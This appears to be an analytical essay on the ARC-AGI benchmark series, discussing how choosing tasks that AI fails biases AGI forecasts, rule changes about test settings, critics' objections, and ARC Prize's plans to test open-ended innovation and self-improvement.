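ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap a moving target by definition, which is why each new version of the benchmark focuses on something AI still does badly. Critics can reasonably ask whether AI could ever pass such a series of tests.

ARC Prize has a good case for moving to harder tests, since a test that every leading model passes can't show what those models lack. The final standard, Chollet's criterion, has not changed since December 2024. ARC Prize also said what a perfect score would mean before any model had achieved one. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, the game developer Lukas Donkers, who worked on the third version of the test, says that solving it would not mean AGI had arrived, but failure to solve it would show that AGI had not.

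Donkers is right that failure can be stronger evidence than success. But if failing the test is strong evidence that a system is not AGI, passing it must be at least some evidence that it is. The strength of that evidence depends, as with the software projects, on how likely a narrower system is to pass.

ARC Prize has also changed its rules in favour of AI. After OpenAI showed that memory settings greatly improved Sol's score, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, according to an update to The Decoder's report. He asked only that developers report the settings and the cost clearly. He still ruled out harnesses built for the test.

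ARC's designers have changed how much they claim for a high score over the years. In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". In 2024 ARC Prize announced that a solution would at least open up a new kind of programming, in which programs generalise perfectly and reliably. Models now score 98.5% on that version of ARC, and nobody at ARC Prize says that either description fits them. One explanation is that the models learned from large numbers of similar puzzles, which the designers had not foreseen. It still seems fair to say that a high score meant less than the designers first claimed.

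Choosing tasks because AI fails them biases forecasts, even if the method is otherwise sound. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task that ordinary people find easy, and AI fails at 200 of them. AI scores 0% on a test made up of those 200. Two years later, AI fails at only 20, and the designers build a new test from those. AI scores 0% again, although it can now do 98% of the 1,000 kinds of task, up from 80%. Fixing all the tasks before testing any AI would avoid this problem, but ARC's designers choose new tasks after learning which kinds AI fails.

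The low score on a new version is therefore very weak evidence of how far away AGI is. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on a forum about effective altruism, shows how such a score can mislead. It first argues that AI did badly on ARC's first two versions, which it calls a deliberately low bar. The bar was low for people, but the designers of the second version had looked for puzzles that were hard for AI. AI has since cleared both versions, so this argument no longer supports the post's conclusion. The post's other arguments, such as the mistakes that language models make in everyday use, do not depend on ARC.

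Test scores can also make AGI seem closer than it is. Once a test is public, developers may work on the weakness it exposes, so scores on it may rise faster than AI improves at tasks nobody is measuring. A forecast based only on how fast scores rise will therefore tend to put AGI too early, while one based only on launch scores will tend to put it too late.

eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports a related charge from a critic known as scaling01, who thought the scoring method had been designed to produce low scores. Chollet replied that models do well only when people build elaborate software around them. His reply doesn't explain why the scoring needs a square.

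The consultancy Forrester makes a similar accusation against Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. It points out that he helped write the definition based on ten human abilities, then turned to the ten tasks in his bet when people called Astra AGI. Forrester thinks several of those tasks require more than AGI, which is a fair criticism of the task of making a Nobel-worthy discovery. But the bet is older than the definition, so Marcus did not invent a harder standard in response to Astra.

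ARC Prize could reduce the bias by publishing how many candidate tasks it has to try to find ones that AI fails. If designers invented 100 games a year that ordinary people could play, and AI failed 60 in the first year and six in the second, the gap between people and AI would clearly be shrinking. A score based only on the failed games would not show this. The record would also help measure progress toward Chollet's criterion, because it would show how close designers were to running out of tasks that people can do and AI can't.

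### What ARC Prize plans next

In September ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better one. The announcement did not include a name, format or date for the next test. Case and Danger call a test of open-ended innovation ARC-AGI-4 and sketch how their own program might be extended to it.

ARC Prize believes a gap remains between AI and humans, and says on its ARC-AGI series page that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation. A test of this ability would be harder to score than the existing tests, which can count correct grids or finished levels, because an innovation has no answer key. Judges could rate how new and useful each idea was, but they might disagree and would need to know what the system had already learned in training. The designers could instead set a measurable goal and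 leave the method open, which would make scoring easier but the task less open-ended.

Forecasters would learn more about timing from a test of self-improvement than from the current tests. Astra's score shows what one model could do in September 2026. A test that measured how much a model could speed up work on its successor could help forecasters estimate the pace of later progress. They would still need to know how much of the work was familiar engineering with exact feedback, which AI already does well, and how much required ideas that nobody had taught the model.
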